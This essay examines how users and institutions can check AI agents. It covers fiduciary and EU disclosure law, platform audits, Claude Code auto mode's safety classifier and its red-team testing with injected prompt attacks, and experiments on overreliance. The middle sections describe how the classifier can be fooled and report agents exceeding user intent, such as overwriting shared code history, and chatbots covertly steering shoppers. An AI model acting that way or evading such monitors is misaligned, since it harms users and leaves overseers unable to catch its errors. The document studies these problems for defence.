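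Nguyen defends trust in objects more directly. He describes a kind of trust that consists of no longer questioning whether something will work. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't think about whether it will hold, and a walker who trusts the ground thinks about other things. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it in this sense, so she tests every step. People speak of betrayal when solid ground gives way or their own memory fails them. Nguyen says this is because they had let the object become part of how they think and act. He doesn't claim that a rope deserves moral blame, and he accepts that trust in people often involves more than this.

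He also denies that trusting a product always means trusting its maker. A climber has to decide whether her rope is still sound after years of use, and she can't learn that from the manufacturer's good intentions. Similarly, the makers of a machine-learning system can't fully vouch for it if they don't understand how it works.

Nguyen's definition is close to that of Perret and colleagues, who say that trusting means checking less. *Data over dialogue* (2025) criticises a similar definition from medicine, which says that doctors trust a diagnostic system once they stop looking for further information about it. The paper objects that the defenders' only reason for accepting this definition is that it allows people to trust machines. Nguyen can answer part of this objection, because he has independent evidence from how climbers, runners and earthquake survivors talk. *Keep Trusting* proposes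 to end the dispute by treating trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a common core.

The two sides disagree more about what "trust" means than about checking. Nguyen describes what a user does when she stops asking questions, and Ryan identifies whom she can blame if that goes badly. Ryan's argument supports legal duties for the company, but the example of the old rope shows why such duties may not be enough. A well-meaning company can sell an agent that fails, so someone still has to examine the agent.

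### Duties of loyalty

A patient usually cannot judge her doctor's advice, and the law does not expect her to. It makes the doctor a fiduciary, someone who must act in the interests of the person relying on them. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which proposes designing chatbots as fiduciaries, notes that a person who breaks this duty may face heavy financial penalties.

In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should have similar duties towards their users, as "information fiduciaries". Under his definition, quoted in *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020), these special duties concern the information that a business obtains through its relationship with someone. That covers what a shop does with a customer's browsing history, but it may not cover a bad recommendation that used none of her data.

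In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to an assistant's recommendations and actions. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, reveals those that remain and puts the user's interests first. Designers should remove obvious conflicts, such as recommendations that earn money for the system's maker. Users or auditors should be able to inspect the system's goals, and preferably users should also be able to adjust them, for example to give privacy more weight than price. Best of all, the system should learn from the user's own choices what she values.

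That last recommendation is risky, because Twitter's ranking also learned from users' behavior, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. A loyal assistant would need to ask its user what she wants as well as watch what she clicks.

Loyalty to one person can also harm others. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man accidentally double-books dinner on his twentieth wedding anniversary, with his wife and a visiting secretary-general. His AI assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's own manners and values, and that designers should add some hard ethical limits. They admit that if a user had bad values, the assistant would still serve those values.

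Existing law may already forbid some of the conduct in earlier examples. Agency law requires people who act on someone else's behalf to be loyal to that person. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a platform that secretly instructs its shopping agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. The user gets her product but not the full benefit of having an agent, and agency law treats that loss as a harm.

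In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that a provider can commit itself to act for users through the way it designs its assistant. A company that builds an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for users' interests invites them to rely on it, and fiduciary law can treat this as a commitment even if the contract denies it. Lange argues that such companies owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. How much these duties require depends on what the company built the assistant for, how much personal information it invites and how long people are meant to use it. A companion app would have to meet stricter demands than a productivity tool. A general assistant that someone has used for months would normally be covered, but a sales agent consulted once about a kettle might not be.

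Lange argues that a company can break these duties without harming anyone. This matters in cases like the e-book experiment, where readers lost little by choosing one popular novel over another. A rule against causing harm would give them almost no grounds for complaint, but the company would still have breached a duty of loyalty by instructing its adviser to serve someone else. Lange also sees a conflict of loyalty when a company trains its assistant on measures of engagement, retention or satisfaction. The company would then have to eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop the activity.

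Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that companies like Facebook can owe their users loyalty. They give their main reasons in a shorter piece, *Symposium*. A listed company's directors already have a duty to its shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, so it has little financial reason to put users first. Patients know roughly what they agree to when they see a doctor, but surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it classified their interests and traits. Khan and Pozen fear that calling such a company a fiduciary would make people complacent about its power and business model.

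Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, answers that these critics confuse the company, which would owe the duty to users, with its directors, who owe the duty to shareholders. Delaware law, which governs the many large American companies incorporated there, requires directors to keep the company within the law even if breaking it would earn more. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock have shareholders, and they already owe loyalty to the clients they advise on investments. Tuch adds that a strong temptation to exploit customers is a common reason for imposing fiduciary duties, so it can hardly be a reason against them.

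Tuch's legal argument is stronger, but even under the duty, a company that profits from slanted advice would have reason to give as much of it as it could without penalty. That incentive also varies by plan, since Khan and Pozen's point about advertisers applies much more strongly to ChatGPT's free users than to someone who pays for an ad-free plan.

Under a duty of loyalty, a court checks the company's conduct after someone sues. It can order the company to produce documents that no customer could obtain, including a chatbot's standing instructions, and to pay if it loses. But the customer has to pay for a lawyer first, which isn't worthwhile for a purchase as small as a kettle unless thousands of buyers sue together or a regulator acts for them. Someone must also suspect a breach before suing, and fewer than a quarter of readers noticed bias even in the openly persuasive chatbot. Courts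 have also been slow to accept the idea. When the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* appeared, no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary without a statute, and the article argues that Balkin's idea is more useful as a model for new privacy laws.

### What companies must disclose in the EU

Disclosure rules are meant to give people the facts they need to suspect a conflict of interest. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act, the main law on online platforms, sets such rules for recommender systems and advertising, and the AI Act sets them for chatbots.

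| Subject | Who has the duty | What the company must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations (Digital Services Act, Article 27) | Online platforms, except small firms | State the most significant ranking criteria in its terms and conditions, explain their relative importance, and describe any options for changing them | 17 February 2024 |
| Personalised feeds (Article 38) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling | Late August 2023 for the first such services |
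| Advertising (Article 26) | Online platforms, except small firms | Show with each ad that it is an ad, whom it is for, who paid if that is someone else, and the main criteria for choosing who sees it | 17 February 2024 |
| Chatbots (AI Act, Article 50) | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | Make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |

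These rules leave large gaps for shopping agents. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. A shop that sells only its own stock does not fit this definition, and it is debatable whether a chatbot that writes its own answers does. Since May 2022, a separate EU rule has required any trader that shows search results to disclose when someone has paid for a higher rank. That would cover a sponsored flight at the top of a list of results, but it is less certain whether it covers a recommendation made during a conversation.

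Under the chatbot rule, a shopper learns only that she is talking to a machine, not who gave it instructions. Article 27, the rule on recommendations, provides more useful facts, but it puts the ranking criteria in the terms and conditions, where few people will find them. Aguirre and colleagues predicted this problem in 2020. They wrote that if companies only have to declare their conflicts of interest, they will either bury the declarations in terms of use that nobody reads or repeat them so often that people dismiss them, as they do with privacy notices.

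The platform pays to write these disclosures, but the user has to read them, so much of the burden stays with her. She also cannot tell whether they are true. National regulators and the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, enforce the Digital Services Act and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for faults in the public ad archive that large platforms must keep. The maximum fine for breaching the chatbot rule is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

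A disclosure that no shopper reads can still be useful to a regulator or a journalist, who can compare it with what the system does. But in the laptop case, they wouldn't have learned much from that comparison. The component that ranked the laptops used only the buyer's answers, so an accurate description of its criteria would have revealed no problem.

### Independent audits

The Digital Services Act relies on auditors as well as on users who read its disclosures. Article 37 requires every platform and search engine above the 45-million-user threshold to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the service has met its duties under the Act, including those on ads and recommendations. The service must give them access to its data and premises and answer their questions, so they can examine much that an ordinary user cannot. The first audit reports came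 out in late 2024.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor. To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars firms that have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous year, limits a firm to ten years in a row with the same platform, and bans fees that depend on the result. The auditor still has a reason to please a client that could hire a competitor next time.

Each audit ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to say how it will make them or why it won't. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential passages. A negative opinion does not automatically lead to a fine, but the Commission can use it as a starting point for an investigation.

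A platform can pass the audit even if its recommendations aren't good for its users. Under Article 27, an auditor checks whether the platform has described its ranking criteria accurately. A feed that gives a reply ten times the weight of a like could pass, as long as the terms and conditions say so. The auditor must also examine how the platform assesses wider risks, such as effects on public debate and mental health, which comes closer to users' interests. But the audit doesn't cover whether the assistant recommended the right laptop to a particular buyer.

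To answer that, an auditor would have to test the agent as well as read the documents. It could send in artificial shoppers with known needs, switch the sponsorship from one laptop to another, and see whether the questions or recommendations changed. The e-book study used a similar method, assigning sponsored titles at random. An auditor with this access could catch slanted questions that neither the shopper nor a reader of the ranking rules would find.

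### Reviewing each action automatically

Courts and auditors look at an agent's conduct long after it happens, but if an agent is about to publish a private report, someone or something has to stop it within seconds. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model to do this. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans.

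Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the system sorts the agent's actions:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately.
2. Edits to files inside the user's project also go ahead, because she can review and reverse them later.
3. Most other actions, including system commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them.

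The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before making a final decision. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

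That second look also let more harmful actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted. The quick stage missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, someone might ask Claude to clean up a proposed code change. Claude then decides to overwrite the project's shared history, which a colleague would probably have asked about first, and the classifier treats the cleanup request as permission.

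The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but Anthropic removes Claude's explanations and the contents of the files and web pages it reads. Otherwise, Claude might give the classifier a convincing excuse for a bad action, or instructions planted in a web page might influence the classifier as well as Claude. But without this information, if Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some extra facts, such as whether a code repository is public.

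When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If no user is present, the process stops. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

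Each review uses some computing power, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced an early version, warned of a small effect on cost and speed. In August the company stopped charging Claude Code customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the reviews. But if the classifier allows a harmful command, the damage is to the user's own files and systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users therefore still have to check the changes where a mistake would hurt them most, but they can save their attention for those few decisions.

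Auto mode also doesn't protect users from slanted recommendations. Its classifier checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A chatbot that recommends an overpriced flight hasn't deleted or leaked anything, and the user authorises the purchase when she agrees to buy the ticket.

### Is the classifier safer than the user?

Anthropic compared sessions from real use that its safety system had flagged. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode also did better at every other level of severity it tested. But it gives no sample sizes, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap could be chance.

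The company was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison either way, because those who approve actions by hand may have riskier work or may be more careful.

Counting only flagged sessions can also make auto mode look much safer when it has prevented no harm and only triggered more false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 in every 10,000 sessions are seriously harmful in both modes, and that the safety system flags all of them. If it also flags 149 harmless sessions with manual approval and 407 in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode could easily produce more false alarms, because it lets Claude work for longer without stopping. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the number of harmful sessions as a share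 of all sessions in each mode.

A model also did the grading. If it has the same blind spots as the classifier, it will tend to miss the harmful actions that the classifier let through. Human approvers make different mistakes, which the grading model may be better at finding. Both effects would make auto mode look better in the comparison. Human experts could reduce this doubt by grading a random sample of the sessions without knowing which mode each used.

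The figures are therefore weak evidence on their own. Anthropic's controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, which gave people and the classifier the same dangerous commands, avoids most of these problems and supports the same conclusion. That conclusion applies to users as they typically behave. Anthropic said in its earlier account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

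### Who checks the checker?

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, was one of two outside organisations that Anthropic brought in to test auto mode. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so any improvement could not be due only to Anthropic fixing the examples it had seen. Of these attacks, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

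The other test is weaker evidence for auto mode than its headline result suggests, because the attacks almost never succeeded even without auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios in which instructions hidden in a web page or other material were meant to hijack the agent, and tried each one ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. When nothing reviewed the agents' actions, 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The testers had also tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who tuned them against the current ones might do better.

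Outside testers need checking too, as Castelfranchi and Falcone's point about trusting auditors implies, and so would anyone who checked them. Another layer of checking helps only if it can catch mistakes the layer below misses and the people who run it gain nothing by keeping quiet about them. A classifier built by the agent's own provider may miss the same mistakes as the agent, and the provider may gain by not reporting those it catches. A court does better on both counts, but it acts only when someone complains.

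Publishing audit reports can partly offset an auditor's dependence on its client. A large platform in the EU has to publish its audit report even if the opinion is negative, and a rival, a journalist or a regulator can then look for what the auditor missed. A company that commissions a test of its own safety system usually doesn't have to publish the results, so the public may hear only about the tests that went well. A user deciding how far to trust a seal of approval can ask who paid for the test and whether the company would have had to publish a failure. She needs to find this out only once for each provider, which takes far less time than checking every recommendation.

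## Does more information help users catch errors?

Users who have to check an agent themselves usually get more than just an answer. Chatbots give reasons and links to web pages, and some shops label sponsored products. Supporters of providing this information expect it to make checking easier, so that users accept fewer wrong answers. Sceptics expect it to make every answer more convincing, including wrong ones. To test this, researchers plant errors and count how often participants accept wrong answers and how often they accept right ones.

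### When following an explanation was easier than doing the task

In most early experiments, explanations either left people's acceptance of an AI's wrong answers unchanged or increased it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the explanations didn't help because they saved people no effort. In a reading-comprehension test, for example, studying the AI's explanation took about as long as reading the passage.

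In one experiment, 340 participants solved mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the highlighting accepted wrong exits less often. Following a highlighted path is much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

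Another 170 people received the path as a list of steps such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the line, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves, and it worked no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong exit. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent also reduced overreliance, as the decision rule for checking predicts.

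These results show that people will use an explanation if it saves them enough work. However, the researchers gave every wrong explanation a visible flaw, and the maze that exposed it was on the same screen. A chatbot can argue smoothly for a wrong answer, and the facts that would refute it are usually not on the screen.

### Reasons and links from a chatbot

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with chatbot answers. The researchers gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. Its answers appeared alone, with an explanatory paragraph, with three web links, or with both.

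| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants often accepted wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between the rows matter more than the absolute rates. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as the sceptics expect. Links increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, which supports the other side. When participants got both, the links lost most of their protective effect against wrong answers.

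A provider could still have an honest reason to prefer explanations. If people behaved the same way with a more reliable chatbot, explanations alone would lead to more correct final answers than links alone once the chatbot was right more than about 75% of the time. The 75% figure is a new calculation from the table. The provider could then truthfully report that explanations made users more accurate, even though they also accepted more of the chatbot's errors.

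Most participants, 189 of 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, they usually stuck with the wrong answer, although the links generally led to accurate and relevant pages. Links also raised participants' average confidence when Theta was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

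Links can make people trust an answer more without helping them catch its errors if they never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, either because they found problems or because they were already suspicious.

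Another experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one and found no detectable change in trust across 5,495 ratings. Participants could hardly have missed a broken link if they had clicked it.

### The original text or another AI's opinion

Software can also find the relevant evidence or judge it for the user. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of help with giving people the whole source. Their 162 participants judged 15 details that an AI had extracted from news articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

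| Help available | Seconds per correct judgement | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% |

(The acceptance rates are calculated from the published averages.) The groups' overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 86%, and the differences could have been due to chance. But people who read the AI's explanation caught about 40% of the errors, compared with 74% for those who read the full article and 81% for those who read the paragraphs. The gap between the explanation and full-article groups was 1.18 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

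Suppose a user checking 100 such answers reads paragraphs instead of explanations. At these rates, she would spend about 13 more minutes and catch about 12 more errors, but she would also reject about 10 more correct answers. That would be worthwhile for someone compiling medical data, but perhaps not for someone settling a bet.

The result is weaker evidence against second opinions than it looks. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. An AI told to look for mistakes might have helped more. But a provider could also present an AI as a checker while instructing it to justify answers, and customers would not see the instruction.

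The paragraphs also have limits. On lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the AI's explanation and somewhat more accurate than those with the paragraphs, though the second difference may be due to chance.

### Testing the answer against something independent

In these experiments, information helped most when people could compare the answer with something the agent had not written, such as a maze, a web page or a news article. Explanations that only supported the answer tended to make people more likely to accept errors.

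Users can sometimes catch an error using only their own knowledge. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, so other differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

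People who are easily misled may also check the wrong source. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 participants completed three tasks with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. Those who resisted it tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying the chatbot's response. Those who accepted it kept going back to what the chatbot had said. Rereading the same response provides no new evidence that it is correct, though it may feel like checking.

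Scientists who use AI to write code can test it independently by running it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts of how scientists had judged such code. Just over half mentioned running it, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. Running a program shows whether it works, but a scientist exploring new data may not know what the correct result looks like. The scientists' confidence in their judgement of the code had no reliable connection with the methods they reported, but it rose with their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

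*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment that does not fit the simple pattern. The researchers asked five groups of 25 people to judge AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had finished school but could seldom solve such problems, and the researchers gave them no outside source. Each person judged eight answers.

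People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones. With an explanation that argued for the answer, they accepted 58.0%. With arguments for and against, they accepted 46.9%, while acceptance of right answers rose from 60.4% to 67.7%. AI wrote all the arguments, so more AI text seems to have helped participants even without an independent source. The arguments against may have drawn their attention to a doubtful step that they could check using what they remembered from school.

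Palod and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the model's full reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw the two-sided explanation. Full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged and increased acceptance of right ones to 75.0%. Each rate for wrong answers also comes from only about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

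User ratings would be a poor way to choose between these formats. Participants called the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time, the two-sided one 72% and the full reasoning 57%, but they accepted the most errors with the one-sided explanation.

An explanation is useful evidence only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. For example, a route that passes through a wall or a contradiction that the reader can spot can reveal an error. Fluent prose is not useful evidence, because a language model writes equally well whether its answer is right or wrong. Independent sources help because they usually don't contain the provider's errors.

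### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

By the same reasoning, a warning that appears beside every answer should do little, because it doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. In another, researchers made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims from an AI influenced them as much as before.

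More specific information looks more promising. In three kinds of task, people caught errors better when they read descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. In work the review also covers, Steyvers and colleagues matched the confidence expressed in an AI's explanations to the model's internal confidence. People then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The explanations still came from the agent, but the confidence they expressed now varied with the chance of an error.

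Marking individual words as uncertain has had less consistent results. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested this on 400 people solving logic problems and estimating numbers from images. They also tested a permanent disclaimer and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Blanchard and colleagues report that each method reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but that people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Some grew more confident after poor decisions.

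*PaperTrail* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment more favorably, saying that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective. It adds that highlighting uncertain words or leaving out the direct answer often slowed users down. It also cites two recent laboratory studies in which signs of uncertainty reduced overreliance or helped people catch errors. These findings are compatible if a display can make people more cautious about everything without showing them where caution is needed.

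### When the problem is a motive

In nearly all these experiments, the planted errors benefit nobody, so the results do not show whether the same information would help a shopper notice that an agent was working for a seller. The e-book experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* is an exception. Its warning and "Sponsored" label had no clear effect on what people chose.

The published margins of error are consistent with anything from a slight increase in sponsored choices to a fall of about 12 percentage points. The comparison is also less reliable because the group without labels took part in January and the group with labels in February.

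A shop can attach an accurate "Sponsored" label to a product whatever the chatbot says, but the label does not help a reader judge whether the book suits her or whether another would suit her better. The researchers suggest that participants noticed which books had labels but did not connect the labels with the chatbot's arguments. The chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

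Links to sources might not have helped much either, because the chatbots rarely invented facts outright. A reader who checked every factual claim about the recommended book could have found most of them accurate and still missed the steering. The comparison table in *Just Ask for a Table* would also show the alternatives, but the researchers tested it only on language models. It is unclear whether travellers would ask for such a table, or read one that a site showed automatically.

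Preference ratings cannot show whether more information helps users catch errors, because people may well prefer an answer that steers them towards a worse product. *LLMAdBench* contains 18,576 human judgements of chatbot answers with advertisements in different positions, with and without labels. It notes that the effects of disclosure have had little systematic study, but its own data show only which answers people prefer.

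Researchers also seldom measure whether users become suspicious at all, the step at which users most often failed in the e-book experiment. Blanchard and colleagues separate suspecting an answer, verifying it and relying on it. According to their table, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined suspicion. A study that records only the final choice cannot show whether a user never suspected anything, checked and missed the problem, or found it and bought the product anyway.

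### An experiment that would settle the matter

Existing experiments often change several things at once. An explanation may contain facts that make an answer easier to test, but it also adds persuasive prose. Researchers need to vary how hard an answer is to check separately from how persuasive the explanation is. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a related design that varies the errors in a model's reasoning independently of how confident the model sounds.

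Suppose participants choose a mobile phone plan for a fictional household and keep part of any money they save. The researchers can calculate the best plan, so they know exactly what a bad recommendation costs. Half the participants can open the prices and terms of every suitable plan with one click. The others must search several pages for a few minutes to find the same facts. Within each half, everyone gets a one-line recommendation, and some also get a persuasive paragraph that adds no relevant facts.

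Most recommendations should be good, so that rejecting everything is a losing strategy. Some participants would get a bad recommendation because the agent misread a price, and others would get an equally expensive one because a sponsor paid for it. In the sponsored case, everything the agent said about the plan would be true, but it would leave out a cheaper plan that suited the household just as well. The researchers would record whether participants became suspicious, opened the evidence or found the problem, and what they chose.

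The experiment would need about 2,400 participants. Links reduced acceptance of Theta's wrong answers from 78% to 68%, and detecting an effect of that size takes about 300 people per group if each person sees one bad recommendation. Two levels of effort, two levels of persuasion and two kinds of bad recommendation make eight groups. Testing whether persuasive prose cancels a benefit of that size would take about 4,800 participants.

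If those who want to equip users are right, people with easy access to the evidence should accept fewer bad plans, even when they also read the persuasive paragraph. If the sceptics are right, the paragraph should make people accept more plans, both good and bad, and open the evidence less often, even when it is one click away. Easy access to the evidence might also help people catch the misread prices but not the sponsored plans, if they look up only the plan the agent recommended. Designers would then have to show users the alternatives, because a link that confirms the agent's claims would not reveal what the agent had left out.

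## Do people keep checking as an agent's record grows?

In most of the experiments on explanations and links, people saw only a few answers from an agent they had just started using. These experiments can't show how closely people check an agent that has worked well for them for months. The model of earned trust predicts that they will check less often but never stop completely. It also assumes that every check reveals the truth. If the remaining checks reveal very little, people might behave as the model predicts and still be unsafe.

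### Paying to check in the laboratory

In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke (2014) charged people for checking and recorded how often they paid. They paired 152 students at the University of Heidelberg for twelve rounds of a Trust Game. In each round, the first player could play safe, which gave both players 15 tokens, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could share the gains, which gave the first player 30 tokens and the second 25, or keep 50 and leave the first player with 5.

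Some first players learned automatically what their partner had done. Others found out only if they chose to look, which was free for one group and cost the other group 5 tokens, a third of what a first player gained when her partner repaid her trust. The second player never learned whether the first had looked.

First players looked all 233 times they trusted their partner when looking was free, but 119 out of 254 times (46.9%) when it cost 5 tokens. Most paid to look in the first round, but after the fifth round not looking was more common. Still, first players trusted their partners about two times in three in all three groups.

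Perret and colleagues compare this pattern to their trusting cooperator, and the total amount of checking is also close. Over twelve rounds, a player with the model's default settings would check the first three rounds and a quarter of the other nine, or 44% in all. The close match is partly luck, because the defaults are assumptions rather than estimates from data.

First players cut back on checking only after early checks had shown that their partner was repaying their trust, so they were responding to a record and not just saving tokens. Many players, however, did not fit this pattern neatly. The published version, Goeschl and Jarke (2017), also called *Trust, but verify?*, added a group who could never check. Pairs in that group still achieved almost half of the possible gains, so some people will trust a partner who has no visible record.

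Checking less reduced the first players' share of the earnings. The second players expected fewer checks as the game went on, and they cheated more in the second half. First players who had to pay for checks received 47% of the pair's joint earnings in the first six rounds and 39% in the last six. In the other two groups, first players received about 45% in the last six rounds. The first players who had to pay for checks did not anticipate this loss, and were as confident in their partners as players who had full information.

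This is good evidence for the model's prediction about how often people check, but it doesn't show how well they check, because anyone who paid to check saw the truth. The students also knew exactly what their partner stood to gain by cheating, which chatbot users seldom know.

Some AI models behave similarly. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had teams of AI agents play a survival game in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin and acting on a wrong answer could be fatal. When a teammate was always right, four of the six models checked roughly 60% to 85% less than versions of themselves with no memory of earlier games. Checking rose again after the teammate failed.

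### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent, as they gain experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

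Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops or the user steps in. Anthropic's explanation is that someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run steps in when it goes wrong. If so, experienced users still check the agent's work, but in a different way.

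Interruptions are a poor measure of checking, though. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests they were following the work. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who stops an agent because they are tired of waiting has not checked its work. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

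The rise in automatic approval also has several possible causes. Some new users may not yet have changed the default. The heaviest users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February must have run about five a day. Most importantly, Anthropic measured how long people had used Claude Code, not how well it had worked for them. The model predicts that people check less after a good record, but users who simply got bored with approving actions would produce the same curve.

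For the company's own staff, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions fits the model, but staff may have been watching just as closely as before, since a better agent needs fewer corrections.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude estimated that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step of a long task is tedious, so people may supervise long tasks less, even though an early mistake in one would waste more work.

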